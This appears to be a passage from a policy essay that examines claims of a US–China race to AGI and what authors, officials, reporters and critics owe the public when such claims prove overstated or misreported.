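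Hendrycks and colleagues have a much stricter view of acceptable risk than most people who call for a race. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stay near that level. They fear that officials in a race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI, which is more than 30,000 times higher.

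The paper is less of a reversal than it looks. Schmidt and Work's 2021 letter and Wang's letter to Trump didn't mention AGI, and someone can consistently want America to lead in chips and adoption while opposing a bid for superintelligence. But readers of "America Must Win the AI War" could not have guessed that Wang opposed such a bid. In their executive summary, Hendrycks and colleagues blame a "bitter race" on governments' hopes of military dominance without mentioning that two of them had urged America to win. A good correction would have included this and appeared somewhere as prominent as a full page of the Washington Post.

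It is also unclear how much their plan would reduce the danger. Openness about data centres would probably help, but threats of sabotage could start a war if one government misread what another was building.

In June 2025, Wang left Scale AI to lead Meta's new superintelligence lab. In the March paper, he and his co-authors had described corporate efforts to build superintelligence as "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way. Someone can consistently oppose a government project while running a private one, but Beijing may see little difference between the two.

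Schmidt changed his emphasis more publicly. In August 2025, he and the researcher Selina Xu argued in the New York Times that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI could leave America behind China in using existing AI. They still warned about falling behind, but they had moved further from the idea of a race to superintelligence.

### What does Aschenbrenner owe?

It isn't clear whether Aschenbrenner has changed his mind about China. He predicted that China would race to AGI, not that it already was, so he has no false claim to retract on that point.

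He could make that prediction testable by saying when he expects China to start racing and what that would look like. If he still believes it, he should explain why China's plans for adoption haven't changed his mind, and if he doesn't, he should say so at the top of the essay, where new readers will see it. He sent his investors an apology when the fund lost their money, and he owes at least as much explanation to people who took his advice on national policy.

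### People who repeat the claim

Reporters can't investigate every statement an official makes, and Jacob Helberg's claim that China is racing towards AGI is news even if it is wrong. But libel law doesn't generally excuse people for repeating what someone else said. It does often protect fair reports of official documents, partly because the public needs to know what they contain. Helberg made his claim to Reuters, and it went beyond the Commission's report, so reporters had more reason to check it.

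The Reuters story, in the version carried by ThePrint, gives readers useful warnings by describing the Commission as known for hawkish proposals and noting that OpenAI was also asking for more government money. Reuters should also have said whether the report supported Helberg, which Garrison Lovely was able to check the same day.

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* says that Helberg "highlighted China's rapid advancements in AGI". "Highlighted" implies that the advances are real, whereas "said" would have left that open. Helberg had also spoken of a race towards AGI, which is different from making rapid advances in it.

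Lin (2026) writes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that practically every congressional briefing mentions China's goal of leading in AI by 2030. Anyone giving such a briefing should add that the goal isn't a deadline for AGI, because even a true claim can mislead people who often hear it without context.

Small errors matter too. When the 2024 report came out, the government technology site MeriTalk quoted the Commission as writing that AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The executive summary on the Commission's website uses "surpass". "Usurp" is much more alarming because it suggests that AI would take something over. Either MeriTalk misquoted the Commission or the Commission changed the word, in which case it should have added a note.

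### Critics who reassure too much

Critics of the race also have a duty of care, because false reassurance could leave America unprepared. The claim that China isn't racing to AGI is fairly well supported, but saying there is no race at all is much too broad. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are racing in other directions, partly because of limits on what the industry can do and partly because of Beijing's priorities.

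Luong leaves open whether China chose its approach or adapted to a lack of chips. Critics who cite China's plans for adoption should also leave this open, because if a chip shortage is the main reason for the approach, China's aims could change once it has enough chips.

They also shouldn't leave out evidence that helps the other side. For example, the House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese models (2026) has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. The committee has political reasons to emphasise the threat, but a critic who says China's AI policy is about productivity and ageing, and leaves out the military, is being selective too.

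Critics should also say what would prove them wrong, and if it happens, they should tell Congress promptly that the evidence has changed.
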